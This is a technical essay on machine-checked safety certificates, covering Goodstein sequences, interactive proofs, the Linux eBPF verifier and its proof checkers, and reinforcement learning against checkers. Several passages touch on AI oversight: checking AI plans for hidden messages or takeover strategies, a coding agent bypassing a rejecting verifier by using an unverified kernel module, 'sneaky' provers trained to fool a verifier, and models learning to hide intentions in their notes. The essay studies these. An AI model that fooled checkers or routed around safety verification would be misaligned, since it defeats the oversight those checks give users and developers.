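The numbers in a Goodstein sequence seem to grow without end, but Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (Kirby and Paris, 1982) showed that the standard axioms for whole numbers aren't enough to prove this. A checker that requires a proof from those axioms that a program always halts would therefore reject every program that counts the steps each starting number takes to reach 0. A checker that allows the usual axioms of set theory could accept one.

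The process takes five steps starting from 3 and more than 10 to the power of 121 million steps starting from 4. The certificate requirement rules out a function that no computer could evaluate at 4 by running the process.

### What a time limit restores

This is typical of what the requirement rules out, because a program that runs for too long is useless in practice even if it would eventually stop. Suppose the company changes the specification to "stops within T(n) steps", where T(n) might be n³ or 10¹². A wrapper can enforce this by counting steps and returning a default when the count reaches the limit. Every function that some program computes within the limit then has a certifiable program, and the counting makes it only a little slower.

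The same trick shows how slow any program for g must be. If a program for g always finished within n³ steps, 2ⁿ steps, or any other limit that a certified program could count off, adding the counter would make it certifiable. But g has no certifiable program, so every program for g must exceed every such limit on infinitely many inputs. On inputs where a program for g finishes within the limit, the version with a counter also gives the right answer.

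Adding a time limit to a program therefore removes almost all of the practical loss from requiring proof that it stops, provided that the recipient has a safe default if time runs out. Checkers such as the one in the Linux kernel already require programs to finish within limits. But a certificate that a program stops within 10¹² steps doesn't guarantee that it will finish its calculation by then, so a user who can't tolerate the default still needs a proof about the original program.

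### Longer programs for the same function

A function can also have a certifiable program that is far too long to use. In *On the Size of Machines* (1967), Manuel Blum proved that restricting a programming language can have this effect. One such restriction requires every loop to fix its number of passes before it starts, so that every program stops. Blum's result implies that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some function has a program of length s in an ordinary language, while the restricted language can compute it only with programs longer than f(s).

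This can also happen with certificates. Consider a list of all pairs of programs and certificates that the checker accepts and that together have fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Let h(m) be one more than the output of the mth program on input m, or 0 if there are fewer than m programs. By the diagonal argument, none of these programs computes h, so any certified program for h must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, including its certificate.

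An ordinary program for h is short. It contains a copy of the checker and a few lines to go through the pairs and run the right program. Unlike g, h also has a certifiable program, because only finitely many of its values are above 0. The producer can write a program that looks up those values in a table and returns 0 for every other input, and this program obviously stops. But writing the table would take more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe.

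Here too, a time limit greatly reduces the practical importance of the result. If the short program for h always finished within 10¹⁰⁰ steps, adding a step counter would produce a certified program only slightly longer. Since every certified program for h is enormous, the short program must take more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps on some inputs, which is too long for anyone to wait.

This argument works for stopping because a counter can enforce a time limit. If the user insists on an answer, the argument doesn't help with a requirement such as "answer 'unsatisfiable' only when the formula has no satisfying assignment". No known quick test can catch every wrong answer, so the producer needs some other way to convince the checker.

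### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

In an interactive proof, the checker asks the producer questions that depend on random choices, and accepts the claim if the answers are consistent with each other. A false claim is very unlikely to pass. The checker can use this method to confirm some claims that may have no short certificate, such as the claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

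Take the formula

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b).

The checker and the producer first turn it into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, and "and" becomes multiplication. The result is

P(a, b) = (a + b − ab)(1 − b + ab)(1 − a + ab)(1 − ab).

P is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so adding up its four values counts the satisfying assignments. The producer claims that the total is 0, and the exchange goes as follows:

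1. The producer adds P(a, 0) and P(a, 1), leaving a as an unknown, and sends the result, s(a) = 2a − 2a². The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 0.
2. The checker picks a random number for a, say 5, and calculates that s(5) = −40. The producer now has to show that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = −40, so it sends a polynomial t(b) that should equal P(5, b). The checker confirms that t(0) + t(1) = −40.
3. The checker picks a random number for b, say 3. It calculates P(5, 3) from the formula itself, gets 14,014, and confirms that t(3) is the same.

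The checker can use the number 5 to catch false claims, even though it means nothing as a truth value. If the formula had a satisfying assignment, the correct s(0) + s(1) would not be 0, so the producer would have to send a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the wrong one will almost certainly have the wrong value at a random point. The producer will then have to defend another false claim with one fewer unknown. Finally, the checker compares the producer's last polynomial with a value it has calculated itself.

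With 100 letters and 400 brackets, there are 100 rounds and each polynomial has a degree of at most 400. If the checker does its arithmetic modulo the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, a false claim passes with probability at most

100 · 400 / (2¹²⁷ − 1),

which is less than one in 10³³. A producer could make a billion false claims and still have almost no chance of getting one accepted.

The method works only if the producer can't predict the checker's choices. A producer that knew the checker would pick 5 could send a wrong polynomial with the right value at 5. A record of the exchange doesn't convince anyone else, because the two parties could have agreed on the numbers in advance. Designers often replace the checker's random choices with a cryptographic hash of the messages so far, which turns the exchange into a text that anyone can check. The guarantee then depends on the hash function, and the producer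 can privately try many false proofs before sending one.

Interactive proofs can establish far more than the absence of a satisfying assignment. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) mentions the main theorem, IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which a fast checker can confirm every "yes" through such an exchange. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and coNP, as well as questions about strategy, such as whether a player has a move that wins against every reply.

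A commenter in Wentworth and Christiano's exchange sorted some worries about AI in a similar way. Checking that a plan contains no hidden message is more like a coNP question, because the check has to cover every way of reading the plan. Checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world may be closer to PSPACE. These are only analogies, since nobody has stated either question precisely enough to assign it to a complexity class.

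Whether a program with a limited amount of memory ever writes outside its block is a PSPACE question. If such a program is safe, a customer with unlimited computing power could therefore convince the company of it, even if no short certificate exists. Real customers don't have that power, and they would have to do almost all the work. In the example with 100 letters, the checker handles 100 fairly small polynomials, but to produce just the first one directly, the producer has to add up P over 2⁹⁹ (more than 10²⁹) settings of the other letters.

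In effect, the producer has to count satisfying assignments, which theorists expect to be much harder than deciding whether any exist. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) cites Seinosuke Toda's theorem that every question in the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of classes that includes NP and coNP, reduces to counting of this kind. A SAT solver may be able to refute a formula with 100 letters in a fraction of a second, but its reasoning doesn't supply the sums that the exchange needs. Writing a DRAT proof for such a formula would take much less computation than producing those sums.

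The producer has less work to do if it only has to prove the result of a calculation it has already done. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) presents interactive proofs in which the producer's work is at most polynomial in the size of the calculation. The checker does very little work if the calculation splits into many parts that can run at the same time. But such a proof shows only that a program returned a certain output for a certain input, and the company wants to know about every input.

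### Goals that nobody has written down

For all of these tasks, someone could state exactly what counts as success. Wentworth argues that most real tasks aren't like that, and gives the example of shopping for the refrigerator that is best by his long-term values. To treat this as an NP problem, he would have to write a logical circuit that has a satisfying input exactly when a particular fridge is the best one. He says he has no idea how to do this, even if the circuit could contain a perfect simulation of him, because his stated values and the values his choices reveal both differ from his long-term values.

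One reply is that the task isn't in NP, but that this is a misleading way to describe the difficulty, because complexity classes sort tasks that have an exact mathematical statement. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is one such task. It probably isn't in NP, but with enough computing power we could do it by trying every assignment and counting the ones that work. Nobody can describe a calculation that would find Wentworth's best fridge, even with unlimited computing power.

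If a buyer could write a fast program that scored any fridge according to his values, he could simply score every fridge in the shop and buy the one with the highest score. The difficulty is therefore in stating the goal, and neither a faster computer nor an interactive proof would remove it. Even a practical algorithm showing that P = NP wouldn't help, since it too needs an exact statement of what to look for.

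Two of Wentworth's other examples seem to have a different cause. In one, a hundred workers each make one part of a product, which fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, the worker who made one of the connectors can't tell whether that connector caused the failure. In the other, a biology paper reports that a certain protein affects the inflammatory response during a type of skull surgery, but the paper alone doesn't include enough information to check the result. People could state quite precisely what it means for a connector to work, or for the protein to have this effect. They lack evidence, which they could get by testing the connector or repeating the experiment, though both might be expensive.

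Other goals can be specified, but only with a lot of work. Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor to write part of an app in C. He expects that writing a formal description of what he wants would take at least as much work as writing the code, if he understood what he wanted well enough to describe it at all. A proof from the contractor would spare him from checking the code, but he would still have to write the specification.

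## The Linux kernel's verifier and the safe programs it refuses

Writing a specification is more worthwhile when many programs share it. The Linux kernel lets users load small programs that run inside it through a system called eBPF, which descends from the packet-filter interpreter in Necula and Lee's 1996 experiment. All of these programs must meet the same requirement, roughly that they never crash or hang the machine. Before the kernel runs one, a checker called the verifier examines it and rejects it if it cannot establish that the program is safe. Developers have worked under this rule for more than a decade, so there is good evidence about which safe programs the verifier rejects and what developers do when that happens.

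In 2014, people first used eBPF to process network packets and to record what the kernel was doing when an event occurred, according to Alexei Starovoitov, one of eBPF's lead developers, in the slides *Modernize BPF for the next 10 years*. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes how eBPF has since spread to storage and to deciding which task a processor runs next, with much larger programs.

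They also list what the verifier checks. A program may use only the memory it has permission to use, and must treat each piece of data as the right type. It must release every lock it takes, stay within a small stack and eventually finish. It can reach the rest of the kernel only through about 200 approved functions. The list doesn't include whether the program does its job, and Dasu and colleagues note that the verifier doesn't enforce many higher-level properties, such as proper error handling.

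### Ranges in place of values

Developers usually write eBPF programs in C or Rust, and a compiler translates them into bytecode, a simple machine-level language. The verifier reads only the bytecode and some information about data types. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) divides the verifier's work into four passes. The second pass follows every path through the program to decide whether it is safe, and the last two optimize the program and turn it into instructions for the processor.

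The verifier can't try every input, so it keeps track of what each register might contain. It records the smallest and largest possible values, and which bits are certain to be 0 or 1. If a program reads one byte from a packet, the range is 0 to 255. If it then uses that byte as a position in a table with 64 entries, the verifier rejects the program, because the position could be 200. If the program first stops when the byte is above 63, the range on the remaining path is 0 to 63, and the verifier accepts the access.

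The producer supplies no loop invariants, so the verifier may have to follow a loop through many iterations. To save work, it drops a path when it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, successful path already covers. It rejects a program if checking it requires processing more than one million instructions, counted over all paths. The number of paths can double at each conditional jump, so even a short program could exceed this limit if the verifier could never drop any paths. Exceeding the limit is not evidence that a program is unsafe.

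### A buffer with room for 800 bytes

The verifier also rejects some safe programs because it tracks each register separately. *Keel* describes a program that records two stack traces, which are lists of the functions running at a given moment. The program writes the first trace at the start of an 800-byte buffer, and the kernel reports how many bytes that took. The program then writes the second trace directly after the first, limiting its size to the remaining space.

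If the first trace took s bytes, the second starts at position s and has a limit of 800 − s bytes, so it always ends by position 800:

| Length of first trace | Second trace starts at | Its maximum length | It ends by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 300 | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| 800 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| The verifier's ranges | 0 to 800 | 0 to 800 | 0 to 1,600 |

The verifier records that the start and the maximum length each lie between 0 and 800, but not that one goes down as the other goes up. It therefore allows for a trace that starts at 800 and runs for another 800 bytes, and rejects the program even though such a trace can never occur.

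Testing whether the start plus the length is at most 800 wouldn't help, because the verifier would narrow its range for the sum but not for the start or the length. The developer could instead limit each trace to 400 bytes. The second trace would then start no later than position 400 and run for at most 400 more bytes, which the verifier can confirm from the ranges alone. But this version is slightly worse, because it would cut off a 500-byte trace even when the other one was short.

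The verifier could accept the original if it tracked relationships between registers, but this would take more time and add complicated code to the kernel, where an error could let in an unsafe program.

### Rewriting safe code until it passes

Jia and colleagues searched the histories of three well-known eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran, for changes that developers had made because of the verifier. They found 72 in which the original program was safe. They sorted the workarounds as follows, and the total of 74 seems to include two cases from other projects:

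| What developers did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split a program into smaller ones or simplified it | 27 |
| Steered the compiler toward bytecode the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Reorganized code to help the verifier keep track of values | 15 |
| Worked around a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote a standard function | 1 |

BMC, one of the programs that developers split, speeds up a widely used data cache by answering some requests inside the kernel. Its design needs only two eBPF programs, one for incoming and one for outgoing messages, but to stay within the verifier's limits, its developers divided it into seven that call each other in sequence. Passing information between them takes extra time. Some of the seven still had too many paths because they loop over the contents of a message, so the developers also limited how much data BMC can handle.

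Other workarounds are hard to understand without knowing how the verifier works. In Cilium, the compiler copied the address of a packet's data with an instruction meant for 32-bit numbers. The verifier treated the result as an ordinary number and rejected the program for later using it as an address. The developers had to write this step in machine-level code so that the compiler would not change it. Aya's developers had to write their own versions of two standard functions for filling and copying memory.

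Verifier bugs differ between kernel versions, which adds to developers' work. Cilium's developers once had to avoid a valid memory access because some kernels in use still lacked the fix for a verifier bug.

Most of the programs in the 72 cases kept their function, but the false rejections took up developers' time and led to code that is harder to maintain. BMC also lost some speed and capacity. Because Jia and colleagues looked only for workarounds, the cases don't show how often the verifier rejects safe programs.

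Jia and colleagues propose replacing the verifier with Rex, in which developers write kernel programs in the safe part of Rust and the Rust compiler checks most of what the verifier would have checked. A timer stops programs that run too long, and other run-time checks keep the stack within bounds. BMC rebuilt in Rex is simpler than the eBPF version and performs about as well. But Rex adds the Rust compiler to the trusted base. Jia and colleagues suggest keeping eBPF for small programs such as packet filters, which rarely run into the verifier's limits.

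### Correct source code and unacceptable bytecode

To find out why the verifier rejects programs, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, collected 936 reports from question sites, software projects and the kernel's own tests. They rebuilt the programs with one compiler and one kernel version, and 235 of them still failed. In 191 cases, or 81 percent, the programmer had made a mistake. The other 44 had correct source code:

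| Where the fix belonged | Rejections |
|---|---|
| The program's source code | 191 |
| The compiler | 18 |
| The system's setup | 14 |
| The verifier | 12 |

In one of the compiler cases, a program reads a field from a packet that may use either of two versions of the internet protocol. The field's address depends on the version, so the program calculates it in one of two ways, then tests that it lies inside the packet. This logic is correct, but the compiler merged the two calculations in a way that kept the verifier from recognizing the result as a packet address. The verifier rejected the program at a later line, where it read the field. The repair made the compiler produce different code without changing the program's logic.

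The verifier can also reject a safe program because the compiler did too little optimization. Jia and colleagues report that many eBPF programs pass only at one optimization setting, because the verifier is designed for the kind of bytecode that setting produces. A producer can therefore write safe source code and, without knowing it, end up with bytecode that no longer contains the evidence the verifier needs.

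The 81 percent doesn't measure how often everyday rejections are justified, because some reports came from the kernel's tests, which include programs written to fail, and Zheng and colleagues left out programs that newer tools accept. Still, the figure is a useful correction to the workaround study because it shows that many developers who complain about the verifier have written a program with a real flaw.

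### Languages that produce only acceptable programs

Some developers use a small language designed for one purpose, such as monitoring a system, instead of writing eBPF directly. Most of these languages still produce some programs that the verifier rejects. In *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!*, Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025) argue that every valid program in such a language should pass the verifier.

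The language's designers can't calculate in advance what the verifier will accept, since nobody has written down its exact rules. According to Linux's documentation, the only way to find out is to try loading the program. The designers propose putting as little as possible in the kernel. Suppose an engineer wants to know the longest time that each kind of request to the kernel takes. One tiny eBPF program reports when a request starts, and another reports when it ends. An ordinary program outside the kernel, which the verifier doesn't check, matches the reports and calculates the times. The language has only a limited number of basic operations, so its designers can test all the tiny programs on the verifier beforehand.

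This approach guarantees acceptance, but sending every report out of the kernel is slow. Solleza and colleagues measured how much two monitoring tasks slowed down a database:

| Version | Sure to pass? | Slowdown, first task | Slowdown, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized by hand | No | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| Tiny programs only | Yes | 72.7% | 72.5% |
| More of the work moved into the kernel | Yes | 1.2% | 5.3% |

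The last version recovers almost all the lost speed. A compiler could produce it by moving one operation at a time into the kernel, testing the result on the verifier, and going back to the tiny programs if nothing else passes. Solleza and colleagues assembled their version by hand from prepared parts, and designing an optimizer that does this automatically is still an open problem. Some operations can't move into the kernel at all, such as combining two tables of data, which needs loops without a fixed limit.

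The languages also have to omit some features. Solleza and colleagues examined a task-scheduling language that lets programmers calculate memory addresses freely. Its designers would have to remove that feature to guarantee that the verifier accepts its programs, much as websites replace HTML with a simpler notation. Solleza and colleagues think users would lose nothing they need.

### A proof on request

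These methods all change the program, but the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) leaves it unchanged and gives the verifier the missing fact. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, presented it to the kernel's developers in November 2025.

When the verifier can't confirm that some step is safe, it pauses. It goes back over the instructions that produced the values in question, and this time records exact formulas instead of ranges. Let P stand for what must be true for the program to reach this step, and C for what would make the step safe. The kernel sends out the condition

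P and not C.

If no values satisfy this condition, the step is safe. For the program with two stack traces, where s is the length of the first, the condition is

0 ≤ s ≤ 800 and s + (800 − s) > 800.

An SMT solver outside the kernel finds that no s satisfies the condition the kernel sent and writes a proof. The kernel's proof checker confirms that each step follows one of 50 rules and that the proof refutes that condition. The verifier then continues from where it stopped. If the solver fails or the proof contains a mistake, the kernel rejects the program as before.

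The proof for this example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its central idea is that s + (800 − s) is always 800, so the condition would require 800 to be greater than 800. Twenty of the steps only deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

Proofs of facts that look just as simple can be much longer. One of Sun's examples is a nine-instruction program that takes a random number and sets all its bits to the value of the first, which gives either 0 or −1. It then combines the result with −134, which leaves either 0 or −134. The program would do something forbidden if the result were −136. This can't happen, but the verifier tracks each bit separately, and each bit of −136 is possible on its own. The proof that −136 never occurs has 715 steps and takes 17,244 bytes.

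With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 (79 percent) of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and even the largest took less than about three seconds to check. In a later message, *Re* (2025), Sun explains that the 512 programs came from a collection of 1,588 compiled files, many of them near-duplicates. The 79 percent is the share of known rejections that BCF reversed, not the share of all eBPF programs that need BCF.

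Sun's reply also gives a rough list of the error messages in that collection. Several concern values outside the permitted range, a kind of problem that proving a missing fact can solve. Another is that the program is too large, and proving one fact will usually do little for a program whose main problem is too many paths.

Necula and Lee's kernel required a proof for every program. BCF requires one only where the verifier's quick analysis fails, so most producers never need to supply one. This also keeps proofs small. *Keel* reports that an earlier attempt to bring full proof-carrying code to eBPF ended because the proofs were very large.

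The solver has more than half a million lines of code but is outside the trusted base. The checker has about 5,000 lines. Sun argues that the checker is also much easier to maintain than the verifier. Anyone adding a feature to the verifier has to consider how it affects every instruction and every shortcut, while the checker's rules are independent of each other.

With BCF, the computer that loads a program also needs a solver. Proof-Carrying BPF, a related project, produces the proofs when the developer compiles the program. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier to find where it needs proofs, and stores them in the program file. Users then need no solver, but the copy must need proofs at the same points as the kernel's own verifier, which changes from version to version.

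### Thirteen bugs in a small checker

Yalu Cai, Tung-Che Chang and Santosh Nagarakatte set out to describe BCF's proof checker mathematically, and found 13 bugs in it. In *Keel*, they sort them into four kinds:

| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that the checker doesn't check | 1 | Some rules accept any equation |
| Rules that can prove false statements | 6 | A rule about products ignores overflow |
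| Missing checks on a rule's inputs | 4 | A rule for true-or-false statements accepts numbers |
| Memory errors | 2 | The checker writes past the end of an array |

Valid proofs also use the unchecked steps, so the checker has not established that those proofs are valid. In one set of 361 program files, unchecked steps made up 7.2 percent of all steps, and the proof about the 800-byte buffer contains at least one.

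The overflow bug is in a plausible rule for simplifying statements of the form y·a < x·a. For ordinary whole numbers, such a statement is true exactly when a is positive and y < x, or a is negative and y > x. But a computer's numbers have a fixed size. A signed 8-bit number ranges from −128 to 127, so 64 · 2 comes out as −128 instead of 128. With y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the original statement becomes −128 < 0, which is true, but the simplified version requires 64 < 0, which is false.

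A checker that treats a true statement and a false one as equivalent can be made to accept any conclusion. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte wrote a 13-step certificate that starts from this false equation and "refutes" whatever condition the kernel has sent. The certificate never uses the condition, so an attacker who found one like it could reuse it for every unsafe program. They confirmed that a kernel with BCF's checker accepts forged certificates. The danger was limited because BCF was still an optional addition to Linux and Sun had enabled it only for privileged users.

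Sun was probably right that the checker is simpler than the verifier, but its 5,000 lines of fairly independent rules still left room for errors that meant accepting a proof no longer guaranteed that it was valid. Researchers found the overflow bug because they tried to prove the rule correct and the proof failed.

Keel is also the name of their replacement, which accepts the same certificates. They first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean and proved that

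Keel accepts a certificate for φ ⇒ no values satisfy φ,

where φ is the condition from the kernel. They then wrote a version in C, which the kernel can run, and proved that it accepts only what the Lean version accepts. They also proved that it never misuses memory.

The remaining theorem concerns certificates designed to waste the kernel's resources. Keel starts with time and memory budgets proportional to the size of its input. It subtracts from them before any operation whose time or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if either budget would drop below zero. Keel could therefore reject a valid certificate, but none of the 1,891 certificates in the tests exceeded a budget.

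Kernels with the old and new checkers loaded the same 1,226 programs from the collection of 1,588 files and rejected the other 362, so closing the holes in the checker blocked none of the programs that had loaded before. Keel also accepted 16 valid certificates that the old checker had rejected, because it can evaluate more kinds of expression.

Inside the kernel, Keel is 1.3 times as fast as the old checker overall. Both take 12 or 13 microseconds to check nearly all certificates. On the slowest 1.4 percent, Keel cut the typical time from 110 microseconds to 55. The gain comes mostly from storing each expression only once, which lets Keel tell whether two expressions are the same by comparing two numbers. Keel uses slightly more memory, typically 13 kilobytes instead of 10.

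The proofs are much longer than the program. Keel has about 6,600 lines of C, while the proof that it matches the Lean version has 52,398 lines and the proof about time and memory adds another 12,863. Adding a rule takes much less work, because the rules are in a table and each needs only its own short proof. The team added 13 rules, at a median of 35 lines each, without changing any of the C functions.

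Keel can confirm only the condition that the verifier writes. If the verifier miscalculated a range and wrongly classified a step as safe, it would not require a proof. Researchers have proved parts of this range analysis correct in a separate project, Agni, which kernel developers now run in their regular testing.

### Sending a certificate for the whole program

BCF helps little when a program has too many paths, because the verifier still has to explore them. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype that returns to Necula and Lee's original division of work. The producer supplies invariants for every loop, along with a proof, and the kernel checks them without searching or exploring the loop repeatedly. Compilers often already have these invariants but have had no way to pass them on.

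The prototype covers only some kinds of program so far. Fink and his colleagues at the Technical University of Munich report that it does especially well on larger programs, where the current verifier has to explore the most.

Their main difficulty is the specification. The producer needs to know exactly what to prove, and for eBPF that depends on hundreds of kernel functions and the rules for using each one. Those rules now exist mostly as code inside the verifier. Somebody would have to write them down in a form both sides can use and update them whenever the kernel changes.

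### Proving less and testing more

Starovoitov's proposal would reduce what anyone has to prove. He spoke about eBPF and AI agents on May 4 at a meeting for kernel developers in Zagreb, and the group returned to the subject the next day, according to the meeting's programme (bpfconf, 2026). *BPF in the agentic era* (Alden, 2026) reports that the developers were worried because coding agents treat a rejection by the verifier as a limit of the platform and give up.

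A fail-closed rule depends on the producer trying again after a rejection. Cilium's developers had strong reasons to keep trying, but an agent whose user just wants a task done may look for a way around eBPF. It could use a kernel module, an older kind of extension that the kernel doesn't verify at all. Rejecting a safe eBPF program could therefore lead to a less safe result than accepting it.

But agents don't always give up. In Dasu and colleagues' study, a model given detailed feedback after each failure got nearly all of its translations accepted. Their success seems to depend a lot on the error message. In Zheng and colleagues' collection, 47 percent of rejections came with the same general error code, and one common message had nine different causes. The message shows where the verifier stopped, but the mistake is often much earlier.

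Zheng and colleagues wrote a tool that traces a rejection back to the point where the program lost the property it needed. They then gave three language models 75 programs to repair:

| Model | Repaired with the original message | Repaired with the tool's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 | 38 |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 8 |

These figures are for a single attempt. When given a second attempt after a failure, Qwen3.6 27B repaired 30 programs with the original message and 44 with the explanation. The models were much weaker than the strongest available in 2026, and they were told to repair the program, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would persist on its own. But it does suggest that agents would give up less often if the messages were clearer. In August 2026 the kernel's developers adopted a redesigned error report that traces the events leading to a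 rejection, according to the *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c*.

Starovoitov's proposal is more drastic. The verifier would still prove memory safety but no longer prove that programs finish, and the kernel would use run-time checks where a proof fails.

A run-time check would be simple for the program with two stack traces. Just before the second write, the kernel would confirm that the start plus the length is at most 800. The check would always succeed, and the program would run unchanged without a solver or a certificate. A program with a real error would also load, but the check would stop the bad write.

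As with the wrappers around uncertified programs, the only drawback for a correct program is the time the tests take. BCF's proofs avoid that delay, which matters for a program that handles millions of packets a second. A developer could reasonably want both options.

Proof of termination is a natural requirement to drop, since the kernel can use a timer to stop programs that run too long. But stopping a program halfway isn't always safe, because other parts of the kernel may wait forever for a lock it holds. Rex releases everything a program holds when stopping it. The kernel also needs a default result for a stopped program. A packet filter that runs out of time hasn't returned a result, and the default that is safe for a firewall may be wrong for a program that only counts packets.

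This change also wouldn't eliminate all the rejections for complexity. To prove that a loop never writes outside its memory, the verifier would still have to account for every pass, whether or not the loop ends. The Zagreb meeting also covered improvements to how the verifier analyzes loops.

A related system, ePass, adds run-time checks without changing the verifier's requirements. According to the eBPF Foundation, it inserts checks into a program or repairs a rejected one, then submits the result to the verifier again. An error in the part of ePass that adds checks can therefore cause another rejection, but it can't get an unsafe program past the verifier. However, every check must be one the verifier can interpret, unlike the test of the sum in the buffer example.

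Starovoitov also wants eBPF to support all of Rust, so that developers and agents can write ordinary code. In the summary of the talk *Rust-BPF updates* (October 2026), he says that this has already required rethinking how the verifier processes instructions, and that a more fundamental rewrite is still needed.

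## Training models against a checker and the effect on accuracy

Developers who keep rewriting an eBPF program until it loads learn what code the verifier accepts. An AI model can likewise learn what a checker accepts if its training depends on the checker's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model may learn to produce work that is easier to check, or it may learn to fool the checker. It may also become less accurate, because it gets no reward for good work that the checker rejects.

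### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, studied how to train a language model to write solutions that people can check. They first rewarded a model at OpenAI only for correct final answers to grade-school math problems. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

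Their alternative is based on a game that Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A language model called the prover is instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. It should convince a smaller model, the verifier, with a correct solution when helpful and an incorrect one when sneaky. In the main experiment, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size.

Each round begins with a fresh verifier, which learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training examples come from the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier on a separate set of problems. Its reward depends on how the verifier's score for a solution compares with the average for other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

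| Verifier's score | Does the answer fit the role? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Above average by v | Yes | v |
| Above average by v | No | −v |
| Average or below | Yes or no | −1 |

A correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier gets a reward of −1, the same as an unconvincing wrong one, so in this respect the reward fails closed. A helpful prover can even get a higher reward for a mildly convincing wrong solution (−0.5, for example) than for an unconvincing correct one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the prover's two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the math.

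With the reward in the table, the sneaky prover needed more training each round to find convincing wrong solutions, and its errors became subtler. The helpful prover became more accurate. In the main human test, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgments. They judged the solutions the helpful prover wrote at the end of training about as quickly and accurately as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems.

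People also found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge. However, this was a pilot study of ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the two models were the same size, the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues note that better training settings might have helped in both cases.

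The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at about 20 percentage points, with 60 percent accuracy for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the other model.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

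The loss of accuracy may come partly from the game's design. The prover has to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier, so training it to write more clearly may interfere with its problem-solving. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another turn its reasoning into a clear solution. They also worried that training a model's working notes to look good could teach it to hide its intentions.

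Kim and Lee trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the faithful translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work to convince a smaller verifier without changing the final answer. A sneaky version of the translator argued for wrong answers and received the right answer in advance so it could avoid it. When the solver's answer was wrong, the faithful translator lost points for being especially convincing, which discouraged it from making errors look good.

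On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

| Model | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so it cannot have lost much accuracy. Whether its solutions were easier to check matters more, and the evidence for that is thin. Kim and Lee observed that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but they did no human study. The 56.9 percent figure counts all correct answers, including any the verifier did not accept, whereas under a fail-closed rule only accepted answers would be usable.

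The models were small and old by 2026 standards, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. Kim and Lee offer another explanation for the poor result of the ordinary game. Their prover could not reason privately before writing its proof, and letting it do so might have recovered some of the lost accuracy without a translator.

Separating solving from translation still makes sense. SAT solvers already benefit from a similar split, since DRAT-trim converts their proofs into a form that is easier to check. But those proofs then go to a formally verified checker, while Kim and Lee's translations go to another language model.

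### How often checkers reject correct answers

Most reinforcement learning on math problems uses a simpler checker, a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. This checker may reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured such mistakes by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was false. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same rewritten answers. Two of them, both configurations of a single library, disagreed on about half of the cases. For one common configuration, 93 percent of the false rejections among answers it should have been able to handle involved only spaces and punctuation. Models may not produce these variants in the same proportions, so the false rejection rates in training could be quite different.

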